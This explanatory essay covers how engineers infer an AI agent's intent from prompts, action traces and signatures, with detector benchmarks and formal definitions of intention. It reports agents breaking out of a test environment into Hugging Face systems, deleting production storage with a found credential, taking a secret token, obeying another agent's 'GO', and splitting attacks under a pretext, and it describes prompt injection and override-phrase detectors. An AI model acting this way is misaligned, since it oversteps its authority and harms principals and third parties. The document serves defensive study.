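# Measuring What an AI Agent Is Trying to Do: Prompts, Action Records and Cryptographic Signatures Compared

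## What does it mean to measure an AI agent's intent?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that it can call tools, such as a search engine, an email account or a database, and act on the results. Companies let agents file expense claims, change code and handle customer records, often with nobody watching each step. An agent's principal, the person or organisation it works for, has reason to ask what it is trying to do while there is still time to stop it. Engineers look for the answer in the agent's instructions, the record of its actions, and cryptographic signatures on its code and configuration. Much of this work is called detecting or verifying "intent", but the word has several meanings, and evidence that establishes intent in one sense can be nearly worthless for establishing it in another.

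### How an agent runs

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) divides an agent into four components: a model, a harness (the instructions and guardrails the model works under), tools, and an environment, which determines the files, websites and systems the agent can reach.

An agent's run begins when the software combines the builder's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's message into one prompt and passes it to the model. The model responds with text. If that text contains a tool call, which is a structured request such as "open this file" or "send this form", the software carries out the request, adds the result to the prompt and runs the model again. This cycle continues until the model produces a final answer or a question for the user. Because the model can only write text, the agent can affect the outside world only through tool calls.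 A time-ordered record of those calls and their effects, called a trace, is therefore the nearest thing to a full account of the agent's conduct.

In Anthropic's example, an agent is filing receipts from a business trip when the expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent has no information about the cap, so it asks the user for permission to fetch the expense policy from a shared drive, reads the policy, revises its plan and continues. Nobody wrote that sequence of steps in advance. An auditor could read an ordinary program's code to find out what it was for, but this agent's code is a general-purpose loop, so the auditor has to look elsewhere for its purpose.

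An agent's intent can come from the wrong source. Tool results enter the same prompt as the instructions, so anyone who writes a document that the agent reads can try to instruct it. Security researchers call it prompt injection when the agent treats such text as an instruction and follows it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025) describes a recruiter's system that uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model may comply. Database software can keep commands apart from data because it processes the two differently, but a language model predicts the next fragment of text from all the text so far. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection completely.

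### Three kinds of evidence

Prompt analysis uses the text that reaches the model to infer what someone has asked the agent to do. Trace analysis infers a goal from the agent's tool calls and their effects. Signing lets a third party check that an agent's code, instructions or settings are the ones somebody approved.

Signing depends on hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from data. *Digital Fingerprint*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, explains that changing a single bit of the data gives a completely different hash. A digital signature is a value that the owner of a secret key computes for a particular piece of data and that others can check without the key. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, it gives assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody has modified it since. Neither assurance shows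 whether an agent that runs on the data will behave well or badly.

Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) proposed an early scheme that combined several such measures: identifiers to show which agent is taking part in an interaction, real-time monitoring so that the companies running agents or tools could step in, and activity logs for working out afterwards what had happened. They wanted to provide what they called visibility, meaning information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used, though the reasons for use are the hardest of these to establish.

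### Four things that people call intent

Suppose Ruth comes back from a trade fair and wants her company to repay only what it owes her for the trip. That is her purpose. She tells her agent to file every receipt in a folder, and to ask her before claiming any hotel night above the company's cap of $200. That is the assigned task, including its stated limits. It already differs from her purpose, because the folder also holds a forgotten receipt for a dinner with her sister. The agent writes that it will file the receipts and submit the hotel bill, $260 for one night, in full with a note to the finance department. That is its stated plan, which leaves out asking Ruth. But it actually enters $190 for the room and $70 for "conference facilities". The expense form accepts both lines, and Ruth hears nothing.

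Something other than those three apparently guided that last choice. The best guess is that the agent was trying to get the form to accept its submission. An agent's operative aim is the goal that guides its choice of actions, regardless of what anyone told it or what it wrote.

Ruth's purpose is the hardest of the four to observe, and some engineers have stopped trying to observe it. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) replaces the user's "unobservable mental state" with three substitutes: the request as typed, a classifier's interpretation of it, and whatever part of that interpretation the standing permissions allow. The system turns the result into a short-lived certificate that can only narrow the agent's authority. If a user asks for a summary of recent records, the system hides the bulk-export tool, even if the agent's credentials permit an export.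 A certificate like this might have kept Ruth's agent from inventing a conference charge, but it would have done nothing about the dinner, because she asked for every receipt.

Security researchers use the term "task drift" for the gap between an agent's assigned task and the aim it actually pursues. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) defines it as a shift in the agent's governing objective that no authenticated source authorised. For example, an agent assigned to read papers has drifted if it begins sending emails, but an agent fixing a login bug can also update a related security library without drifting, because its objective is still to fix the bug. The distinction is sensible, but applying it requires knowing the agent's governing objective, which is what the measurement is meant to establish.

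Agents' stated plans are not a sure guide to their intent. Even on the narrower question of whether agents do what they announce, findings vary a good deal with the setting. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) compared agents' stated decisions with their actions. When software searched the free text of the reasoning for the decision, 26.4% of one model's decisions and 22.0% of another's seemed to contradict the action. Most of these mismatches were measurement errors, because the text mentioned several options in passing and the software often picked the wrong one. When the models had to put their decision in a labelled field, the mismatch rates fell to 0.7% and 1.8%.

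*Lumen-bench* (2026) looked at 16,822 cases in which models responded to harmful requests with substantive tool calls. In 8.57% of them, the model voiced a refusal or an ethical objection while taking the harmful action. For one model, Llama 4 Scout, the share was about half. Three other models made no substantive tool calls, so their words and actions could not be compared.

An agent's actions can match its announcements perfectly without showing why it acted. If Ruth's agent had announced the two entries before making them, she still would not know why it made two. Developers have not settled how closely a model's written reasoning reflects the process that produces its choices, and *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of tests for this.

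The looseness of the word gets worse in compounds. "Intent drift" is now a technical term with at least three incompatible definitions:

- For Copty, Haiby and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, it happens when an agent's behaviour breaks a profile drawn from company policy, the agent's role and its developer's configuration. They keep the user's wishes out of the profile, because the user may be mistaken or malicious.
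- In *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026), the drift is the user's: someone revises a request halfway through a conversation, and the agent has to keep up.
- *AgenticOS* (2026) uses the phrase for a mismatch between the manifest an agent submits, say "data analysis", and what its code is really for, say scanning a network.

An agent could score perfectly on any one of these and badly on the other two.

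### The dispute over the word

Jeff Pollard, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, argues in *Intent Is The New Epicenter Of Agentic Security* (2026) that security teams should treat intent as a field of its own. "A prompt is not intent," he writes, since a user usually hints at a goal and the agent chooses how to reach it. He defines an agent's intent as the relationship between its assigned objective, the constraints on that objective and the path of action it selects over time. He cites an OpenAI evaluation in which the prompt would have shown only a benchmark task, but the models escaped their restricted environment, reached the internet and broke into the production systems of another company, Hugging Face, while searching for answers.

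The definition is useful for audits because its three terms all leave written evidence. But Pollard departs from it when he says that the intent in the OpenAI case was to satisfy the objectives and not to hack a company. That is a claim about why the models acted, and comparing the objective, constraints and path does not by itself show why.

Jens Ernstberger, whose company Kontext sells access controls for agents, thinks the industry should stop claiming to verify intent. In *Agent Intent*, he complains that the word "intent" is used for the user's goal, the agent's plan, its standing instructions, its permissions, its written reasoning and the behaviour a monitor expects. Some of these are policy and some are guesses, and vendors who say their product "verifies intent" rarely make clear which one they mean. He thinks the practical question is whether to allow the next action now. He cites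 an agent that ran into a credential problem while working on a staging system, the copy of a service that developers use for testing. The agent searched for another credential, found one with broad authority, and deleted a storage volume in production. The credential was valid and the service accepted the call. He argues that a good access check would have considered how broad the credential was, how destructive the command was and what steps led up to it, without any theory of the agent's motives.

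This is a fair description of what a gate can do, but it removes less of the need to consider intent than it seems to. Deleting a volume is normal if deletion is the job, so the gate still needs the assigned task, and Ernstberger does include the user's instruction in the evidence a reviewer should see. He leaves out the agent's operative aim, which matters less for a single call than for later ones, because an agent trying to get past an obstacle may try another route when one is blocked. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) takes the opposite position, that every defence it catalogues ultimately helps determine whether an action fits the user's intent.

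Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, instead separate following the rules from doing what the user wanted. They argue that anyone can check afterwards whether an action kept to rules such as a budget or a list of permitted files, but that its fit with the user's wishes can never be confirmed this way. Only the user's state of mind could confirm it, and feedback is a poor proxy because people judge by how things turned out. They therefore call "verified" intent a category error, and say systems should report a pass or fail on the rules and, separately, an openly uncertain estimate of the fit with the user's wishes. Their example is Verifiable Intent, a standard that Mastercard and Google released in early 2026. They object to its name but not to its cryptography, which binds an agent's purchase to an amount, a merchant and a time window.

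The argument is convincing about Ruth but much weaker about her agent, because engineers can rerun an agent under altered conditions, which nobody can do with Ruth. Bhatia and Neuman also hold that intent has no formal definition. That seems right for what a user meant by a request, but computer scientists have proposed fairly precise definitions of the aims behind a decision-maker's choices.

### A definition in terms of what would have happened otherwise

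The idea goes back to a distinction in moral philosophy between what a person brings about on purpose and what happens as a side effect. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, illustrate it with Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. Bob would not have lit the fire if he had been going to get the money anyway, but he would still have lit it if the car had been going to be destroyed anyway. So he intended to collect the money and did not intend to destroy the car, although he knew it would burn.

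Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start with the rough definition that someone who performs an action intends an outcome if he would not have performed the action had it made no difference to that outcome. They then give a counterexample. Louis plants a bomb at a table where Rufus and Sibella are having lunch, and each death is worth 50 units of utility to him, ignoring the risk of prison. If Rufus were going to die of a heart attack regardless, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and if Sibella were going to die regardless, he would still plant it to kill Rufus. The rough definition therefore leads to the absurd conclusion that he intends neither death.

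The repair is to consider outcomes in sets. Ward and colleagues state the result for a policy π, a rule that fixes what the agent does in each situation it may observe. An agent following π intentionally causes an outcome O in circumstances e when three conditions hold:

1. O belongs to some set of outcomes Y. Each outcome in Y comes with a set of circumstances, and the set for O includes e.
2. For some alternative policy π′ that the agent could have followed,

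   **EU(π) ≤ EU(π′, with Y held fixed)**

   where EU is expected utility according to the agent's own beliefs and preferences, and "held fixed" means that, in the circumstances listed, every outcome in Y takes the value it would have had under π.
3. No smaller Y, and no smaller sets of circumstances, satisfy the inequality.

The inequality holds when the agent would have no reason left to prefer π if Y were guaranteed to happen anyway. Planting the bomb is worth 100 to Louis. If only Rufus's death is guaranteed, the alternative is worth 50, so the inequality fails. If both deaths are guaranteed, the alternative is worth 100, so the inequality holds and Louis intends both deaths. The third condition excludes side effects. If Louis had cared only about Rufus, Rufus's death alone would satisfy the inequality, and Sibella's death would drop out of the set.

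An agent intends the means it chooses as well as its final goal. A robot that resists being switched off so that it can fetch coffee intends to stay on, because it wouldn't resist if it were certain to stay on anyway. This matters because an AI agent's principals tend to worry less about its final goal than about what it will do along the way.

An agent's utilities can't be observed directly, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version, which tests whether the agent changes what it does when the environment is changed to make the outcome certain. They apply it to CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin that normally lies at the far right. One trained agent reliably got the coin. When researchers placed the coin directly in front of it, the agent still carried on to the end of the level. It had been heading there all along, which watching it play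 ordinary levels would not have revealed.

Neither version requires consciousness. The first refers to beliefs and preferences only as parts of a model of how the agent decides. The second refers only to changes in behaviour, so a thermostat that stops heating when the sun warms the room would pass it. Ward and colleagues accept that their behavioural test covers a very broad range of systems, and say that attributing intent becomes more appropriate the better a system fits the model of a rational agent.

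A claim about an agent's intent is therefore a claim about what it would do in cases that did not occur. For example, three explanations fit the two lines on Ruth's expense form. The agent may have split the bill to get it past the cap, it may have misread the invoice and taken $70 of it for the hire of a meeting room, or it may have obeyed hidden text in the invoice telling it to enter the charge in two parts. An observation favours one explanation over another only to the extent that it is more likely under that explanation, and all three predict the same two lines. Engineers can test the explanations by replay, restarting the agent from a recorded point with one thing changed. If they raise the cap to $300, an agent that was trying to get past the cap should file the bill whole, while the other two should still split it. If they remove the hidden text, only the agent that was obeying it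 should stop splitting the bill. A single trace or prompt is evidence for a claim about intent, but the claim also covers what the agent would do in other cases.

Variations can mislead too. In one demonstration by Ward and colleagues, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, because its behaviour changed once the user's knowledge was certain. But the extra sentence probably did more than establish what the user knew. It also named the substance, which may have changed how the model interpreted the text or led it to put harmlessness ahead of helpfulness.

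*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists the conditions that behavioural experiments would need to identify a goal, even in principle. The observer must see everything relevant and be free to redesign the environment, and the agent must maximise utility optimally and carry its goal over perfectly to new situations. Agents that run on language models are unlikely to meet these conditions. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) compares language models with animals. An observer can guess fairly safely that an animal is trying to feed, flee, fight or mate. With a language model, both the goals and the beliefs are uncertain, so a given behaviour fits many combinations of the two. Agents may be easier to study than chatbots in one respect, because they take real actions, which can contradict what they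 say.

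## How are an agent's prompts analysed for intent?

Analysts can examine the text that reaches the model before the agent does anything. Replaying an agent under altered conditions requires a recorded run, and by then the agent may already have taken an action such as sending money. To analyse the text, analysts collect it, label each part by its source, extract the stated purpose and limits, and score the text for signs of trouble.

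### Collecting and labelling the text

The text in an agent's prompts comes from the operator (who sets up the agent and writes its standing instructions), the user, retrieved material such as web pages, and the agent's tools.

The operator's text is the easiest to collect, because most platforms for building agents keep it in a separate field or file. Silverfort's *AI agent intent, explained* describes how the company, which sells identity security software, reads that field and generates a short summary of what each agent is for. Silverfort calls this summary "declared intent" and concedes that it is only as accurate as what the builder wrote. The company also treats instructions that are too generic to describe a real purpose as a finding.

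The remaining text arrives while the agent runs, so software has to intercept it. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) describes a common arrangement in which a detector scores each tool result before it enters the prompt. If the score is too high, the software drops the result or stops the task and asks a human.

Labels matter because a sentence can be legitimate from one source and an attack from another. "Enter the charge in two parts" is an instruction if Ruth types it, but an injection if it is hidden in the text of her hotel invoice. Labels can also reduce false alarms. Sheltron, one of the detectors Liu tested, accepts a tag giving the source of a text. When Liu tagged harmless tool results as tool results instead of "other", the share that Sheltron flagged fell from 28.6% to 10.6% on one benchmark and from 85.6% to 4.4% on another. The specific tag did not consistently improve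 detection. With the threshold reset so that Sheltron flagged 1% of harmless results with either tag, it caught fewer attacks with the specific tag on the first benchmark (20.1% against 30.3%) and slightly more on the second.

### Extracting the purpose and the limits

Researchers generally use a language model to analyse prompts for intent. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) extracted purposes from 199,249 conversations, giving the model only the user's turns so that the assistant's replies could not distort the summary. With an agent, the same precaution keeps injected text out of the record of what the user asked for.

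Extraction methods differ in how they treat unstated limits. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) splits a request into a goal and two to eight conditions, and forbids the model from adding conditions that are not in the request. *RunAgent* (2026) asks for one requirement per item, including implicit limits where the task makes no sense without them.

From Ruth's message, a strict extractor would get a goal (file every receipt in the folder) and a condition (ask before claiming a hotel night above $200). It would get no rule about describing charges truthfully, because Ruth didn't think to include one. A looser extractor might add that rule, which the $70 for "conference facilities" would break, but it might also invent a limit Ruth doesn't want, such as refusing any receipt that isn't itemised. *SkillFusion* (2026), which extracts limits from files of operator-written instructions,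 has the model mark an item as uncertain when the text supports several readings. That seems the better design, because the software can then enforce the explicit limits and ask a person about the doubtful ones.

### What the scores are for

Some scorers check for a harmful purpose, such as a request for help breaking into a network. Others check for injected instructions, mostly in retrieved material and tool results, or for departures from the agent's declared job. Zenity's *Beyond Authorization*, from another security vendor, suggests labelling every prompt with a purpose such as "attempting to access financial data". A company could then bar research and development staff from triggering any action aimed at pay records, even if the agent's permissions allow it.

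Scoring for departures depends most on the extraction step, because the scorer needs each agent's stated purpose. A request for pay records is routine for a payroll agent but alarming for one that books meeting rooms. A request to break into a network, by contrast, is suspicious at almost any company, so a developer can build one scorer for all its customers. Some mismatches show up before the agent receives any requests. Silverfort gives the example of a support agent whose builder declared that it was for questions about order status, but which can also write to the billing database.

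### Rules, classifiers, embeddings and judges

The simplest scorers are fixed rules. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) uses 26 detectors built from regular expressions, patterns that match particular sequences of characters, such as "ignore previous instructions". Rules take almost no computing power to run and anyone can see why one fired, but somebody has to write and update them, and an attacker can get past them by rewording. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, where the message reads like a con artist's plausible request and may contain no suspicious phrase for a rule to match.

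A trained classifier is a model that has learned from labelled examples to give each text a score, usually between 0 and 1. The operator chooses the score above which a text raises an alarm. Training requires both attacks and harmless texts, including harmless texts that look like attacks, which Zenity calls hard negatives. Most of these classifiers are small by the standards of language models and need little enough computation to run on every tool result.

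Probes need even less computation. A probe is a small classifier that reads activations, the numbers that the agent's own model computes as it processes text. The model computes these anyway, so the probe adds very little work. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a simple probe on a model with 27 billion parameters would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, or fragment of text, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations. However, a probe needs access to the model's internals, which a company renting a model over the internet normally lacks.

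Embeddings offer a way to compare a request with a declared purpose. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Software usually compares two embeddings, **a** and **b**, by the cosine of the angle between them:

**similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)**

A value near 1 means the texts are close in meaning, and a low value suggests the request lies outside the agent's job. The method needs a description of the job and a threshold, but no examples of attacks, and it runs a small model once for each new text. However, it detects differences in subject matter better than differences in consequences. "Send the receipts to finance" and "send the receipts to this outside address" would probably both score close to an expense agent's purpose.

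The most flexible scorer is a second language model used as a judge. Liu gave a judge the user's request and one tool result, and asked whether the result tried to make the assistant do something the user had not asked for. The score was the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" as the first word of the reply. A judge needs no special training and can consider context. However, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) notes that checking every interaction with a judge about as capable as the model it monitors could double the cost of running the system.

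The wording of the question may also matter. Liu's question was about actions, and one judge caught more than 60% of attacks planted in code but only 1% of those that changed how the assistant answered the user's own question. Liu did not try other wordings, so it is unclear whether the wording caused this gap. Kramár and colleagues tried eight other prompts for their own judge and saw no significant improvement.

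The blog post *How to evaluate intent without using LLMs recursively* overstates the problem when it calls judges circular. It argues that language models that could catch injections would not fall for them in the first place, but a judge only has to answer a yes-or-no question about a text, and it needs no tools that it could use to carry out an injected instruction. Liu's two judges, both small models, caught between 54% and 78% of injections in tool results at a 1% false alarm rate. One of them had finished training before the main benchmark was released, so it could not have memorised the answers. The objection is stronger when an attacker writes text to fool both the judge and the agent, which Liu did not test.

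### How detectors perform in tests

Liu's evaluation covers fifteen injection detectors and the two judges. It uses two simulated workplaces for agents. AgentDojo has office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, and τ-bench has customer service tasks for a shop and an airline. Liu first ran the correct tool calls for each task without a model, so that every result was sure to be harmless. Liu then planted attacks in the data, reran the calls and counted a result as injected if it differed from the clean version. A third benchmark, BIPIA, has attacks inserted into emails, tables and answers about code.

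Two detectors, ProtectAI v2 and PIGuard, each flagged about 30% of the harmless AgentDojo results at their default thresholds. These false alarms would have stopped 69% of tasks with ProtectAI v2 and 60% with PIGuard. PIGuard gave its maximum score of 1.00 to a tool result confirming that a password had been updated. Liu then reset the thresholds so that each detector flagged 1% of the harmless texts in each test set, and measured how many injections it caught.

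| Detector | AgentDojo tasks stopped by false alarms (default threshold) | Caught on AgentDojo | Caught on τ-bench | Caught on BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prismor | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron | 28.9% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Meta's Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
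| Llama-3.1-8B as judge | not reported | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

A team that chose its detector by BIPIA score would have picked PIGuard, which misses almost every attack on AgentDojo. Liu traced the difference to training data, which for PIGuard included 1,116 full BIPIA inputs. PIGuard had also trained on 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts and not inside tool results. This did not help, as PIGuard caught 52.1% of the tool results carrying an attack it had trained on and 55.8% of those carrying a new one. Horizon-Labs had trained on tool results containing planted instructions, and Liu found none of the benchmarks' attacks in the five training sources searched.

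Even the good figures are best-case results, because Liu used fixed, published attacks and set the thresholds on the test data. On BIPIA, every detector except PIGuard missed most injections that asked for an unrelated but harmless task. A principal may worry less about these than about a stolen file, but they still replace the assigned task with someone else's.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, found a similar weakness in probes trained on 18 datasets of harmful and harmless text. He measured the chance that a randomly chosen malicious text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. When the test texts came from the same datasets as the training texts, the figure was 0.996. When he tested on each dataset after leaving it out of training, the figure fell to 0.912. The probes could partly succeed by recognising where a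 text came from. If every email from one collection is harmless, a probe can learn to recognise that collection without learning anything about attacks. Even 0.912 may overstate how well a detector would work in practice. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) points out that a detector that ranks texts acceptably can still block too many legitimate prompts.

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how well probes and judges recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. As a judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Google has since superseded, caught 91.4% of short attack requests and flagged only 0.3% of ordinary coding prompts. But it also flagged 14.1% of harmless security questions, such as how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. When another model rewrote the attack requests as stories, detection fell to 79.3%. The best probe for ordinary prompts flagged 0.1% of them and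 5.4% of the security questions. It caught 90.3% of the plain attack requests and 72.4% of those rewritten as stories, at a tiny fraction of the judge's cost.

False alarms therefore most affect people whose legitimate work resembles an attack. Anthropic acknowledges that, while it works to improve the classifiers for Claude Fable 5.1, a 2026 model with strong hacking skills, they will keep blocking some benign or borderline uses.

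### Why most alarms can be false

A false alarm rate of 1% sounds low, but its effect depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose that an operator screens 1,000,000 prompts, of which 100 are malicious, with a detector that catches 95% of malicious prompts and flags 1% of harmless ones. It flags 95 malicious prompts and 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are right. In general,

**share of alarms that are right = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)**

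where p is the share of prompts that are malicious, d is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate. On a test set that was half malicious, the same detector would be right in 99% of its alarms, which is why results on balanced benchmarks can look so much better than life with the product.

False alarms are a bigger problem for agents because they read many texts in one task. If an agent reads 30 tool results and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance that at least one stops the task is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) accordingly treats false alarms as a main drawback of operating detectors that block prompts.

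A second check helps a great deal if its mistakes differ from those of the first. If it has the same error rates and runs only on the 10,094 flagged prompts, it flags about 90 of the 95 malicious ones, so the operator misses about 10 attacks instead of 5. If its errors are independent of the first detector's, it also flags only about 100 of the 9,999 harmless prompts, and 47% of the remaining alarms are correct. But if the two tend to make the same mistakes, and the second check flags 10% of those harmless prompts, about 1,000 false alarms remain and only 8% of alarms are correct.

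It is hard to get independent signals from detectors that work in similar ways. *WAInjectBench* (2025), a test of detectors for agents that browse the web, found that combining them helped substantially against malicious emails and messages but barely helped against some other attacks, where the strongest detector alone caught much the same cases. Cunningham and colleagues had more success pairing a probe with a separate classifier. The pair's scores on attempted attacks agreed less closely than those of two separate classifiers. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Go Rogue*, takes a second signal from outside the text by combining injection scores with system logs of the data an agent accesses.

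In December 2025, Anthropic ran the pairing from Cunningham and colleagues on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 to detect requests for help with weapons such as chemical and biological ones. The system checks the prompt first and then the reply as the model writes it. The probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges for refusal, compared with 0.38% for an earlier version. At that rate, a million exchanges would lead to 500 refusals. If 100 of the million were malicious and the system caught them all, the other 400 refusals would be mistaken.

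The tolerable error rate also depends on what an alarm triggers. Zenity uses a sensitive detector to flag prompts for analysts, with a language model that filters the alarms before they review them, and a stricter detector to block prompts immediately. A false alarm takes up some of an analyst's time in the first case and stops the user's task in the second.

### What the text adds

Despite these errors, prompt analysis has the advantage that it can begin before the agent acts, while a record of the agent's actions cannot. A scan of Ruth's hotel invoice could find hidden text before her agent's model reads it, and so before the agent enters anything on the expense form.

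Prompts also state purposes. Zenity compares a request to summarise a customer's email with one to extract all financial figures from any document the agent can reach. Both might begin with similar tool calls, and only the text makes the difference plain. Ruth's instruction to ask before claiming more than $200 a night likewise appears only in her message, and without it an auditor would have no reason to think the agent should have asked her. But if a scan of the invoice found no hidden text, the agent might still have been dodging the cap or misreading the bill, and the prompt would not show which, because it would be the same in either case.

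## When do prompts fail to show what an agent is trying to do?

Even a perfect detector of attacks and harmful requests would often leave an agent's aim unclear. Some requests contain too little detail to determine what the agent will do, some users lie about why they are asking, and the task can change after the agent has started. Agents' written reasoning, which developers hope will supply the missing information, doesn't always match what drives the agents' choices.

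### Vague requests

The prompt "Find and fix the bug" describes a result and almost nothing about how to get it. An agent might read an error log or take an administrator's password, and the prompt neither allows nor forbids these actions.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September, describes an agent that went beyond its prompt. A user asked the agent to investigate duplicate notifications. It looked through the settings of a running service, found a secret token and used it to read Slack messages as if it were the service. Nothing in the conversation gave it permission to take the token. This happened in a simulation in which OpenAI replayed its own staff's old coding tasks with Astra, and another model made up the tool results. Across 54,218 tasks, a monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses for behaviour that a reasonable user would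 strongly object to, compared with 73 for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Such cases are rare, but someone who read only the request about notifications would have had no reason to expect one.

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, measured how much depends on what a request leaves out. They wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each of 69 routine engineering tasks, such as deleting old branches of code. The versions differed in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified the object, and how far the damage from a mistake would spread. The correct action for each task stayed the same, and software checked what had changed after each run.

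When the instruction identified the object exactly, the agent did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of the runs in which it acted. With the vaguest instructions, which used phrases like "the old one" that fitted several objects, that share fell to 8.6%, and in 75.1% the agent changed something it shouldn't have. Agents acted almost as often when a mistake would spread (64.0% of runs) as when it would be contained (65.5%). Two of the three models were small, and the agents ran without asking permission for each command, so these rates are probably worse than those of current agents in ordinary use.

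The same prompts can lead to different behavior depending on the model and the software it runs in, and an analyst who sees only the prompts can't predict the difference. Given the same 2,208 prompts and the same software, Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped to ask the user a question in 38.3% of runs and DeepSeek-v4 in 1.7%. A third model, Codex-5.1-mini, asked in 10.5% of runs in that software and 31.8% in its developer's own software.

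Agents overstep their limits much less often when the prompt states them. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmless jobs, such as tidying a folder that also held the only backup of some passwords. When the prompt spelled out what the user had authorised, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, never went beyond it. When the researchers removed that passage and changed nothing else, Claude Code overstepped in 17.1% of runs. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, saw a similar effect when it tested Astra for OpenAI on simulated hacking exercises. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

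A prompt with explicit limits is therefore a better guide to what the agent will do, partly because the limits change what it does. But a principal, like Ruth, can only write down the limits she thinks of.

### Pretexts and divided requests

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that was using Claude Code to break into organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and got into a handful. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, and the agent did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work.

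The operators concealed their purpose by presenting the work as defensive testing by a legitimate security firm. Their software also divided each attack into technical tasks that looked legitimate individually, and Claude carried them out without recognizing the attack. The prompts misrepresented the operators' purpose but described each task accurately enough, so an analyst who compared them with Claude's actions might have concluded that the agent was behaving well.

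Splitting a request into parts hides its purpose, which shows only in how the parts relate, so the natural response is to analyse whole sessions. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) separates harm that a monitor can recognise in a single message from harm that appears only in context. It also notes that an agent working through a split request typically does smaller harms, such as accessing credentials, before the final one. A monitor that follows the session may therefore be able to intervene before the worst harm occurs.

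A made-up example shows how weak signals can add up. Suppose that one session in 10,000 is malicious, and that a certain kind of request is twice as likely in a malicious session as in an ordinary one. If each such request counts as independent evidence, it doubles the odds, so that after n of them

**odds that the session is malicious = 2ⁿ / 9,999**

One request raises the probability from 0.01% to 0.02%, which is still too low to justify any action. Ten raise it to about 9%, and fifteen to about 77%. Evidence would still build up in a real session, but more slowly, because requests within a session are usually related. In the espionage case, the sustained activity eventually triggered detection, though only after the campaign was under way. Anthropic later clarified that at the campaign's peak the agent made thousands of requests, often several per second.

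A pretext is harder to deal with, because an intruder posing as a security tester would send many of the same requests as a real one, and a longer session of such requests doesn't help tell them apart. The difference is whether the target agreed to the test. The user's prompts can't prove that, so the company running the model would have to check another way, such as by contacting the target. Detectors also do worse against people who adapt to them.

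### Instructions that arrive later

An agent's prompt grows as the agent works, so an analysis of the first message covers less and less of what the agent has read. The Hugging Face break-in that Forrester's analyst cited shows how much can change after that message. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that were working on hacking exercises, some of which may have had no solution. OpenAI had meant the agents to work alone, but they found a way to leave messages for one another.

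One of these agents planned to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. It wrote in its reasoning that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure outside its task, and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which the first agent treated as authorisation to carry on. The first agent's original prompt had set an exercise and contained neither the new target nor the supposed permission.

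Later text alone doesn't establish an agent's aim either. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board joined the attack. Some of the others wrote that it was unethical and left.

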